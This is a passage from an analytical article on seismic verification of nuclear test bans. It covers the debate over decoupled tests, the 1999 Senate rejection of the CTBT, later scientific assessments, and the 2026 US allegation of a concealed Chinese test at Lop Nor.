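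Weapons scientists gave some support to the claim that small tests are useful. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that tests of up to 500 tons would let American designers study how a weapon's boost gas ignites. This gas undergoes fusion inside the core of a fission weapon and greatly increases the weapon's yield. Bruce Tarter, the director of the Livermore laboratory, said in 1997 that tests had to be at least 500 tons to help check the tools for assessing weapon performance. He thought tests of even a few pounds would be useful for assessing safety.

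Two other opponents, Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official, and Robert Barker, who had led the American negotiators in the dispute over Soviet yields, argued that a state could threaten a city or military base with an accurate weapon of 1 or 2 kt. The weapons scientist John Foster believed that designers could test devices with yields of tons to hundreds of tons and confidently scale them up to strategic yields. He warned that if Russia did this while the United States kept its promise not to test, American allies might lose faith in US protection and build their own nuclear weapons.

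Supporters replied that a country could learn little from very small tests. The physicist Richard Garwin judged that explosions of 100 tons would have little value for developing nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged that the United States might miss very small tests, but pointed out that this was also true without a treaty. She expected the treaty to improve monitoring, making such tests easier to detect and deter.

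The opponents had good reason to say that some useful tests could escape detection. But JASON and Tarter were describing what the United States could learn after decades of testing, and a country without that experience might not learn as much from a 500-ton explosion. Albright's reply did not refute part of the opponents' case. Without a treaty, the United States could respond to a secret Russian test by testing too, but under a ban it would first have to withdraw from the treaty.

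The debate also covered inspections. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, doubted that a council with many non-nuclear states could make sound technical decisions. Shelby thought the 30 votes needed to approve an inspection would be hard to get, while Senator Joseph Biden counted the likely members and concluded that enough of them would vote for one out of self-interest. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences expected the council to approve a well-supported request against a "state of concern" but foresaw difficulty if the suspect was a major power.

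Decoupling entered the debate partly through Senator Trent Lott's mistaken claim about hiding a 70 kt test. Lott drew on Larry Turnbull of the Central Intelligence Agency, who had argued more carefully. Turnbull judged that a state could build a large cavity for far less than the cost of producing the nuclear material, and that it could contain the debris in salt and, with more difficulty, in hard rock. He considered decoupling credible and thought that anyone monitoring a test ban should allow for it.

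On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty. It received 48 votes in favour, far short of the required two-thirds majority, with 51 against and one senator voting present. The Heritage Foundation's *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* attributes the defeat to concerns that the treaty was unverifiable and unenforceable and would force the United States to disarm. But the arms control specialist Pierce Corden points out that senators also wanted assurance that American weapons would remain reliable without tests. Even a perfect seismic network could not have provided that assurance. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the science for maintaining weapons without testing should be "beyond any reasonable doubt".

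### The assessments of 2002 and 2012

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences provided the detailed public assessment of monitoring that the Senate debate had lacked. It found that a complete international system could detect and identify a test of 1 kt or more in any environment if the tester made no effort to hide it. The threshold was 100 tons for coupled explosions in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, and 10 tons or less at some places of special interest, such as Russia's test site at Novaya Zemlya.

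The Academy took only two ways of hiding an underground test seriously, decoupling and setting off the device near a large mine blast. It concluded that no state could confidently hide an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt. That limit is a judgement, since seismology alone would allow a larger one. If analysts can identify a coupled explosion of 100 tons and a cavity weakens the signal 70 times, a test of up to 7 kt could escape identification. The Academy considered 7 kt implausible because the tester would have to overcome many other obstacles at once. It dismissed claims that a state could hide 20 or even 50 kt, because even in a suitable cavity, explosions of that size would look like coupled ones of about 290 to 710 tons.

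The assessment assumed a finished network, but in November 2007 only 37 of the 50 primary seismic stations were certified. Even so, stations as far away as South America had already detected North Korea's test of 9 October 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Analysts placed the explosion within an area considerably smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. About two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada collected a trace of xenon-133 that matched its time and place. These results supported the Academy's figures for ordinary tests, but opponents correctly replied that North Korea had not tried to hide the explosion.

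The National Research Council reassessed evasion in 2012, and its Seismology Subcommittee went further than the earlier report. It judged that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt, with decoupling factors of 50 to 100, were "not credible for countries of concern" and that existing monitoring would probably detect them. It thought a cautious cheater testing in hard rock would have to stay below about 500 tons.

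The report's main new evidence was a decade of recordings from regional stations, which pick up the high frequencies that a cavity muffles least. A decoupling factor of 70 makes a 1 kt test look like a coupled test of about 15 tons. The subcommittee found that the international system could detect an explosion of that size at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists had detected chemical explosions of one or two tons near the North Korean border from about 300 kilometres away.

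Coverage varied by region. The 2002 report put the detection threshold at 30 to 60 tons for most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa, so a test of 2 to 4 kt could escape detection there if decoupling reduced its signal by a factor of 70. Where coverage was not unusually good, the case against secret tests of a few kilotons therefore depended on the difficulty of building a suitable cavity and keeping it secret. The hard-rock limit depends less on that difficulty, because decoupling by a factor of 10 to 20 makes a 500-ton test look like one of 25 to 50 tons, which is close to the network's ordinary threshold.

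### What a secret tester would have to manage

A tester first needs suitable rock, and large, deep cavities are easiest to make in thick salt. The main test sites of Russia, China, India and Pakistan do not have enough of it, and North Korea has no known salt deposits. Salt is widespread elsewhere in China and in Iran. Earthquakes are rare in most salt regions, so any seismic event there would attract attention, although parts of Iran are an exception.

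Soviet explosions in salt left eight cavities large enough to decouple 1 kt or more, all of them in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The cavities they left in Russia could decouple no more than 0.5 to 0.9 kt, and other governments know where these are and can watch them.

To make a new cavity in salt, engineers pump in fresh water and pump out brine. They need about seven cubic metres of water for each cubic metre of salt, so a cavity for a 1 kt test would take some 450,000 cubic metres, or about 180 Olympic swimming pools. Finding that much water would be difficult in dry regions. The engineers would also have to dispose of the brine secretly, perhaps by pumping it into another layer of rock, and then fill the cavity with air. Companies rarely empty such cavities because they may collapse.

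In hard rock, the tester must hide rubble instead. A cavity of the same volume would produce roughly 175,000 tonnes of it, or nearly 9,000 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. Bailey and Barker did not consider this a serious obstacle, because American intelligence had missed the digging before an Indian test despite watching the site closely. Supporters of the treaty answered that an ordinary test needs only a narrow shaft. In their example, the shaft for a 3 kt test has a volume of about 1,300 cubic metres, while a cavity to decouple it has a volume of 212,000 cubic metres. Opponents replied that workers could put the rock in old tunnels or move it when no satellite was overhead. That might work in a large mine, but would be harder at a new site.

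The cavity must then stay open. Several very large cavities in salt below about 900 metres have partly or completely collapsed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used 15 nuclear explosions near Astrakhan to create cavities for storing gas condensate, and most or all of them closed within a few years. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the ground sinking above a cavity by comparing images from different dates. But it detected no sinking after North Korea's 2006 test, so a tester could hope to escape detection by radar.

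Gas leaks are harder to prevent in a decoupled test than in an ordinary one. An ordinary explosion melts the rock around it, which helps to seal in the radioactive gas. In a cavity built for a 1 kt explosion, gas at about 100 times atmospheric pressure pushes on nearly 8,000 square metres of solid wall, and in hard rock it can escape through any crack. Salt is better because its cracks tend to heal. Opponents of the treaty pointed out that testers had learned to contain ordinary explosions. After a bad leak in 1970, the United States carried out 386 more tests in Nevada, and monitors detected accidental releases outside the site from only two.

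The Soviet record is less clear. The Congressional Research Service lists 10 of 28 tests at Novaya Zemlya after 1970 as fully contained, but the Russian accounts that the National Academy of Sciences used report releases from every test there. Almost all the experience with containment comes from coupled explosions. Donald Barr, a retired Los Alamos radiochemist, thought that deep burial and gas-blocking methods would keep nearly all the gas underground, but nobody has shown this for a large decoupled test in hard rock.

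A state testing a new design also risks a larger yield than planned, which would overload the cavity. It may have to repeat the whole process several times, unless it has obtained another country's proven design. With a proven design, one test might be enough, but a full-yield test could be too large to hide.

The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that experts had plausible answers to some of these problems individually, but argued that a cheater must solve all of them together. A state with an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of ten independent obstacles would have an 11 percent chance of overcoming them all. But the obstacles are not independent, because a country with long experience of testing, good mining engineers and tight control of information would be better able to overcome nearly all of them. The argument is therefore strongest for new nuclear states and weakest for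 Russia and China, the countries that worried the treaty's opponents most.

### The case for larger secret tests

Turnbull and the geologist William Leith argued that states could use large cavities to hide tests well above 1 kt. Turnbull claimed that the Soviet Union had hidden two nuclear explosions in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The subcommittee found that 47 open seismic stations had recorded the 1972 explosion, at magnitude 4.6. Its yield was 2.1 kt, and a coupled explosion of that yield should produce about that magnitude, so a cavity could not have muffled it.

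The Ukrainian explosion, of about 0.3 kt, registered magnitude 3.3 in Norway. The signal was about three times weaker than it would have been in hard rock, which the subcommittee attributed to the soft rock of the coal mine. That explains the weak signal without decoupling, but Turnbull's example still partly supports his case, because stations recorded the explosion and outside scientists did not publicly identify it for more than a decade. The New York Times reported it in 1992, and seismologists published their analysis of the Norwegian recordings a year later. The subcommittee noted that modern stations would record such an event far better.

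Leith listed large cavities that engineers had already built, to show that construction was feasible. One was a 61-metre-wide underground skating arena in Norway. But its roof is only 25 to 50 metres below the surface, and American rules after 1970 required even the smallest test to be at least 183 metres down. Leith himself thought that spherical cavities in hard rock for more than 1 kt would be expensive and need technology that few countries had. He assumed that decoupling 1 kt takes a cavity with a radius of 20 metres. If the true radius is 25 metres, a cavity with a 20-metre radius would decouple only half a kiloton.

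Opponents also proposed ways to weaken the signal without digging a huge cavity. Don Linger, a Pentagon scientist, said rock fractured by an earlier nuclear test absorbs more energy from the next one. Experiments with 100-ton chemical explosions in Kazakhstan had shown this effect. The subcommittee acknowledged reports that some nuclear explosions near earlier ones at Semipalatinsk had produced signals about ten times weaker than expected. It regarded this as a modest reduction, similar to that from testing in dry alluvium, but recommended further study. A factor of ten would raise a 10-ton detection threshold at Novaya Zemlya to 100 tons.

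Distance adds to the uncertainty. The international system's nearest station to Novaya Zemlya is 1,112 kilometres away, and its nearest to China's test site at Lop Nor is 783 kilometres away, whereas three stations lie within 420 kilometres of the Nevada site. In 2007 the State Department said that three stations around Lop Nor at distances like those in Nevada would make small events much easier to detect and identify.

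### Hiding a test among mine blasts

A tester could use a mine to explain both digging and seismic signals. But miners usually fire charges in sequence, which makes the signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion with the same total charge. A nuclear device releases its energy all at once, so it tends to stand out. A 1993 study concluded that a nuclear explosion hidden this way should be no larger than about 10 percent of the total charge.

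The largest routine mine blasts register about magnitude 3.9, the same as a coupled nuclear explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons. The subcommittee applied the 10 percent rule to those figures and calculated that a tester could hide 20 to 60 tons. Its summary gives a higher limit of "a few hundred tons". The difference may come from applying the rule to the actual charge, which can be several kilotons, instead of to its seismic equivalent. The lower estimate better reflects how much sequential firing weakens a mine blast's signal.

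To hide a one-kiloton test behind a mine blast, a tester would also need a decoupling cavity, with all the difficulties of building one. Only a limited number of mines regularly produce seismic events above magnitude 3.5, and analysts can compare a new event with many earlier blasts from those mines. Treaty members are asked, but not required, to report single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

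### The yields still in dispute

By 2012 the technical disagreement covered a fairly narrow range.

| Yield | Coupled explosion with the same signal, if the decoupling factor is 70 | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | More than 140 tons | Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical |
| 1 to 10 kt | 14 to 140 tons | Turnbull and Leith thought secret tests possible; the 2012 subcommittee judged them not credible for countries of concern |
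| 0.1 to 1 kt | 1.4 to 14 tons | Some tests could escape; the two sides disagree about their military value |
| Below 0.1 kt | Less than 1.4 tons | Many tests could escape even without a cavity; Garwin saw little value in them, while Foster thought they could help develop larger weapons |

A nuclear test of several kilotons in a purpose-built cavity could settle much of the argument over decoupling at 1 to 10 kt, but the treaty forbids it. Chemical explosions and better regional recordings can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Adding distant seismometers would do little to help detect the smallest tests. That would take cooperative measures, such as instruments at the test sites, which the treaty does not require.

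## The 2026 allegation that China hid a nuclear test by decoupling

For decades, the debate over decoupling was mostly about tests that a government might hide in future. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to conceal its testing. It was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the CTBT, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

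DiNanno gave no yield for the June 2020 explosion. In the official text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he spoke of China "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". Later commentators often mistakenly applied that figure to the June explosion.

### Earlier suspicions and China's denial

American officials had voiced suspicions since 2019. That May, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that China was using explosive containment chambers at its test site, Lop Nor (also spelled Lop Nur), in the western region of Xinjiang. In August, the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not conclude that China had broken its commitments.

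The State Department added in its 2020 report that China had been digging extensively at Lop Nor and had often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. Christopher Ford, who helped prepare that report as a senior official, notes in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that his colleagues drafted it before 22 June 2020 and that it had a classified annex with further information about China.

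On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. The Kremlin warned that Russia would resume testing if the United States did, Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In his Geneva speech, DiNanno said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests, so the accusation helped define what an "equal" American test would be.

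A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. China's ambassador in Geneva repeated this on 23 February and said China had never violated the test-ban treaty. But neither man offered another explanation for the seismic signals, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Nuclear Testing* that China did not comment on them.

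### What the station in Kazakhstan recorded

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the technical details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". Six days later, in a Geneva speech that Newsday reported, he more cautiously called it a "probable explosion" and said he based this on comparisons with earlier explosions and earthquakes.

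The station, at Makanchi, belongs to the International Monitoring System. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its system had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February it added that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time. They were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which the organisation can identify a nuclear test, so it could not assess their cause with confidence.

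Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement came so late. Both statements can be true, because a station can detect a signal that analysts cannot identify. But the first sounded like evidence against the accusation, and the second shows that the organisation's data could neither support nor exclude a small test.

The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, while Osugi puts the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 kilometres from it. The coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found usable signals at only one station, and analysts normally want three. A single array can estimate direction and distance, but both estimates may be badly wrong for a weak signal from so far away. The data therefore neither rule out the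 test site nor show that the event happened there.

NORSAR's seismologists found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they would expect from an explosion. They cautioned that small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single station, and concluded that they "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, told NPR that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

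Natural earthquakes occur near the site, including one of magnitude 4.8 on 27 February 2022. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared recordings from stations in Central Asia and as far away as Alaska, and found that the earthquake's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past Chinese tests. The ground motion from the 2020 event was more than 100 times weaker, so the same kind of comparison gives a much less certain answer.

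### The second signal

The 12-second gap has competing explanations. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German foreign-policy institute, attributes the second signal to the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. In a Science article excerpted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake*, the journalist Richard Stone also mentions a collapse as a possible cause but adds that two small earthquakes could produce the same pattern.

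The collapse theory has some problems. If the CTBTO's two locations are accurate, the second event was much too far from the first to be a collapse, but the locations may not be accurate enough to rule one out. A cavity muffles an explosion best when the surrounding rock stays elastic, so a wall that failed within seconds would suggest that the cavity had not worked as planned. At Cowboy, a salt cavity remained usable after a charge far too large for it. Fractured hard rock might behave differently, but a second signal alone does not indicate decoupling.

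SWP also writes that the recording matches neither a natural earthquake nor typical mining explosions, which is a stronger claim than NORSAR's analysis supports. It adds that national monitoring stations recorded the event too, but does not name any. Such recordings could help determine the event's location and perhaps its depth.

### A search for other small events

Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who had helped analyse the Soviet cavity experiments in Kirghizia, searched the international network's data again for 21 to 23 June 2020. He used waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer looks for signals whose shape matches recordings of a known event. The method can find signals about ten times weaker than routine processing can.

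*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov 2026) reports that the search found 30 events in a region roughly 750 kilometres across, 12 of them on 22 June. The CTBTO's analysts had listed only one of the 30, at 10:38 that day, and Kitov considers its magnitude of 3.87 too strong to mistake for the alleged test. Twenty of the events fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, and he suspects that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, also falls within those hours, though a test crew might prefer to work by day too.

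Kitov does not identify any of the 30 as the alleged test, but his search could easily have missed it. At regional distances the method works only if the known event is within several kilometres of the unknown one. He took his known events from a catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none of them was a Chinese nuclear explosion. Liang cites two specialists at the Livermore laboratory who wrote in 2020 that recordings of past tests might let the international system detect new tests at the same site with yields as low as a few tons.

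His results show how common small events are. If the 30 events had been spread evenly over the region, one would have occurred within 100 kilometres of Lop Nor about every two days. The real rate near the site is probably lower, because the events clustered in places already known for earthquakes or mining. Still, an analyst who searched several years of recordings for a small, explosion-like signal near Lop Nor would have a fair chance of finding one even if China had not conducted a test.

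### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The formula for hard rock, m = 4.4 + log Y, gives a yield of about 22 tons for a coupled explosion of magnitude 2.75. The formula fitted to Semipalatinsk gives about 5 tons. Published estimates are similar. Yeaw's figure was a 10-ton nuclear explosion, or 5 tons of conventional explosive, if the device was tightly coupled in hard rock. NORSAR's range was 3 to 15 tonnes, although Dando had earlier suggested perhaps tens of tons.

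If China used a cavity, the real yield would be larger than the seismic estimate by the decoupling factor. The National Research Council reported factors of 20 to 40 from small chemical explosions in hard rock, but thought a cautious cheater should count on only 10 to 20.

| Yield if coupled | Source of the estimate | Yield with a factor of 10 | With a factor of 20 | With a factor of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
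| 3 tons | NORSAR, low end | 30 tons | 60 tons | 120 tons |
| 10 tons | Yeaw | 100 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons |
| 15 tons | NORSAR, high end | 150 tons | 300 tons | 600 tons |
| 22 tons | Simple hard-rock formula | 220 tons | 450 tons | 900 tons |

The middle of the table agrees with SWP's estimate of 200 to 400 tons, and the bottom row agrees with Dando's view that a cavity could hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. A magnitude error of 0.3, which is quite possible with data from one station, would double or halve every figure.

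SWP gives a factor of "at least" 20 to 40, but the National Research Council offered 40 as the most that monitors should allow for in hard rock. Ford instead cites the factor of 70 from the Sterling test, which took place in salt.

The magnitude alone does not show which column to use. Ten tons packed in rock, 400 tons in a good cavity and 5 tons of ordinary explosive would all produce a magnitude of about 2.75. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. That argument is circular, since the large yield estimate already assumes that China decoupled the explosion. In October 2023, American scientists set off 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosive underground in Nevada for research on detection. That is more than three times the conventional charge that Yeaw's estimate implies for Lop Nor.

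In principle, the high frequencies in a recording could reveal a cavity. Scaling the National Research Council's corner frequencies for 10 kt by the cube root of the yield gives values of about 20 hertz for a coupled 10-ton explosion and 37 hertz for a decoupled 400-ton one. Waves at these frequencies largely die out within 700 kilometres. Recordings from a station close to the test site might have distinguished the two explosions, but those from Makanchi almost certainly could not.

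### Whether Lop Nor suits decoupling

Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site is built into a salt lake and that its geology therefore suits decoupling. They seem to confuse salt at the surface with salt at depth. A tester needs a thick, solid body of salt hundreds of metres underground, and the National Research Council found in 2012 that China's test site does not have enough such salt. China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock, according to Liang.

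The tester would therefore have had to dig in hard rock. If a 1 kt explosion needs a cavity 25 metres in radius, 200 tons would need a radius of about 15 metres and 400 tons about 18. Workers would have had to remove some 35,000 to 70,000 tonnes of rock, or 1,750 to 3,500 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. That is about 20 to 40 percent of the rock removed for a 1 kt cavity, and China was already excavating at the site. The hard rock makes the alleged test more difficult to carry out, but not implausible. It also counts against decoupling factors near 70.

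Kitov argues that gas from an explosion in hard rock could seep out through cracks and reveal the test, whereas thick salt would contain it. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces of the alleged test, but this is weak evidence against a test with such a low yield. The international network's planners hoped to detect a release equal to a tenth of the noble gas from a 1 kt explosion. A 400-ton explosion would have to leak a quarter of its gas to release that much, and a 10-ton explosion could not do so even if all its gas escaped.

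### Satellite images

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the latter taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes but point out that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace. The comparison also covers only the last three months before the event, and a careful tester would probably have finished digging a large cavity earlier.

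Other images show construction at the site. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told NPR that China had expanded equipment areas and housing there and dug at least one new tunnel. Stone reports three new tunnels and drilling rigs 30 metres tall. Renny Babiarz, an analyst of satellite imagery, believes that two shafts dug in recent years are "most likely" for nuclear tests with a yield. But activity since 2020 cannot show what happened in June of that year, and SWP observes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

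### The case that China did test

China has more to gain from testing than the United States. China carried out only 45 acknowledged nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and it is rapidly enlarging its arsenal. Liang summarises the National Research Council as saying that tests with yields between 100 tons and 1 kt could help a country improve its implosion designs and check compact weapons.

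The alleged yield also falls within the range where test-ban opponents and supporters agreed that a state might escape identification. In 2012 the National Research Council's seismologists thought a cautious cheater testing in hard rock would keep its yields below about 500 tons, and most of the figures in the table are below that level.

Ford finds the accusation "highly credible", mainly because he thinks it does not depend on seismology. DiNanno said he knew what yields China was planning, which a seismometer cannot reveal. Ford had access to secret intelligence on the subject until he left government, so his judgement carries some weight. But he cannot disclose what he saw, and he was already urging small American tests before the accusation became public. When NPR asked Yeaw whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer.

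The intelligence may also concern a different kind of test. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites a Washington Post report of 9 March that American agencies believe China has held a series of very low-yield tests. The containment chambers that American officials mentioned in 2019 might suit such tests. Ford describes Soviet steel vessels that could hold explosions of up to 50 kilograms, which by the simple formula would register a magnitude of about 0.1. The event of June 2020 was more than 400 times stronger. If China used such vessels for experiments with a nuclear yield, it probably broke a zero-yield ban, but those experiments would not explain the signal at Makanchi.

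### The case that officials over-read a weak signal

Without the secret intelligence, the accusation depends on a faint signal at one station, from somewhere near a test site in a region that has earthquakes and mines. Specialists took several months to establish that an event of similar size near Russia's Arctic test site on 31 December 1992 was an earthquake. Yeaw all but ruled out an earthquake in his first remarks, but NORSAR's specialists, using the same station's data, did not.

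Decoupling also makes the accusation difficult to disprove. A weak signal, unchanged satellite images and an absence of radioactive gas would normally count against a large test, but anyone who already believes that China used a cavity can take all three as signs that the concealment worked. Rodgers and Bermudez found no indication of a test, and add that if the accusation is true, China must have gone to great lengths to hide the evidence. That is correct, but the same could be said of a false accusation about any other date, so it doesn't support this one.

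The administration had political reasons for making the charge. It came the day after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired, and it supported both Trump's order on testing and his demand that China join arms-control talks. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations based on an inadequate correction for the rock beneath the Soviet test site. The administration's motives are a reason to ask for the underlying data, but they do not make the charge false, and China has an obvious motive to deny a real test.

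An explosion is plausible on the public evidence, but the data are too weak to say how probable it is. A decoupled nuclear explosion would also require a nuclear device and a cavity, and the published recordings offer no independent evidence of either. SWP takes the accusation seriously and thinks Germany should too, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. SWP is less persuasive when it treats the lack of a convincing Chinese rebuttal as grounds for greater suspicion, because China may want to protect secrets at the site whether or not it tested. However, China could have published its own seismic recordings, which would probably reveal less than a site visit.

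### Confidential talks and an experiment in Nevada

Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and their doubts that it was observing the test ban. Private talks may let each side disclose things it would not say in public, but they give other governments no evidence to examine.

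On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), the charge included radioactive tracers, and scientists will use the data to check their models and refine their detection software. American scientists had planned three chemical explosions in this tunnel: one coupled, one partly decoupled and one fully decoupled. Using the same site for all three avoids much of the scaling that made Mill Yard's decoupling factor so uncertain.

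The experiment could show how a cavity changes high-frequency seismic waves and how gas escapes from it, but it cannot establish what happened at Lop Nor. The Nevada tunnel runs through volcanic tuff rather than granite, and researchers still do not know how to convert results from chemical explosives into a decoupling factor for a nuclear device. Even with a perfect model, they would need better recordings of the 2020 event than the single one from Makanchi.

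### Evidence that could settle the question

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how American officials arrived at 22 June 2020. If an intercepted message or a human source gave them the date and time, and they then found an explosion-like signal at that minute, a coincidence would be unlikely. The match proves much less if they started with the signal and then looked for an explanation. The United States could say which came first without revealing the source, although outsiders would still have to trust its word. Yeaw told the Geneva conference that he believed "more will be coming", but in August SWP was still calling for additional information.

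Recordings from stations nearer the event would be stronger evidence, because other governments could check them. The recordings could establish the event's position and depth, and a depth of several kilometres would rule out a test. They might also show whether the ground first moved downward at any station, which would point to an earthquake. China is the country most likely to have such recordings. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

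Osugi suggests that the treaty's consultations, voluntary notices of large explosions and on-site inspections could have helped if the treaty had been in force. Consultation might have produced an explanation. The notices would probably not have helped, because they cover only chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a charge of about 5 tons would account for this signal.

Inspectors who arrived within a few months could have looked for xenon-133 and argon-37. Both have long since decayed, because argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days and xenon-133 has a shorter one. Inspectors today could still find a chamber 15 to 18 metres in radius, unless it has collapsed or been filled in, and could drill for longer-lived products of a nuclear explosion such as caesium-137. They would have to date that material carefully, because China exploded nuclear devices at Lop Nor for more than thirty years.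 If they found nothing, they could rule out a test only in the places they had searched.

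## Why better detection did not settle the argument

By 1999 seismologists could identify much smaller explosions than experts in 1958 had hoped to, yet the US Senate rejected a total ban. Some writers think American governments simply wanted to keep testing. Others think no measurement could have ended the dispute, because governments must decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The sceptics reply that their doubts were sound.

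### The wish to keep testing

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that several American administrations blocked a total ban because they wanted to keep developing new weapons. They point out that the Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a 150 kt limit on tests, knowing that an estimate of a Soviet yield could be wrong by a factor of two. Those administrations reasoned that American monitoring would reveal repeated violations, and that one unnoticed violation would gain the Soviet Union less than the treaty denied it. In the 1980s, opponents of a ban called the same uncertainty a fatal flaw.

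Van der Vink and Paine also see a conflict of interest, because the agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a treaty opposed further limits on testing. They quote a 1988 article by Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on arms control. Gaffney wrote that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban regarded the limitations of CORRTEX, the on-site cable method, "as virtues". CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, so time spent on it delayed work on monitoring a total ban. This is strong evidence of motive, because Gaffney himself thought a ban would harm American security.

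The Reagan administration was also fairly open about its position. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, it held that a total ban would not serve American security at the time. Gallagher (1990) notes in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that the administration did not consider a ban a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. It must therefore have had reasons for opposing a ban besides doubts about verification.

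As early as the 1950s, both supporters and opponents of a test ban had motives unrelated to seismic detection. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials believed that the United States had to test to stay ahead in weapons technology. President Eisenhower saw a pause in testing partly as a way to improve the country's image. In May 1954 he complained to the National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks".

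Some of van der Vink and Paine's evidence is weaker than they suggest. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk in Russia. The Soviet Union accepted, but the United States withdrew the offer because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine count this as part of a strategy for avoiding a test ban, but President Jimmy Carter wanted one. They also point out that the Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. But by their own count it carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987, compared with 62 by the United States, so the pause may have done little to slow its testing program.

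Most of their technical evidence concerns the 150 kt limit. It shows that officials exaggerated how hard that limit was to verify, but a total ban requires monitors to find explosions hundreds of times smaller. Officials may have wanted to keep testing and still have been right that some small tests would escape detection.

In 1993 van der Vink and Paine wrote that progress depended on whether the United States would be willing to stop testing. This was a real obstacle, but stopping the tests did not remove it. The United States had already carried out its last test, in 1992, yet it has never ratified the comprehensive test ban treaty. Many senators could accept a pause that a president was free to end, but not a permanent promise not to test.

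### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher accepts that opponents of arms control exploit doubts about verification, but she thinks the difficulties are real. In her account, governments reach agreement when the people whose consent they need, at home and abroad, want a treaty and believe that workable verification will not be too burdensome. Rival states usually make this harder by setting up systems in which each side checks the other, which leaves both tempted to cheat and to use inspections for spying. Opponents of a treaty can then make this design problem worse.

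Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), takes the history up to the Clinton administration. It finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder. According to the University of Maryland, Gallagher was executive director of the Clinton administration's test-ban task force, which sought support for ratification. But she had already set out the book's main argument in her 1990 dissertation.

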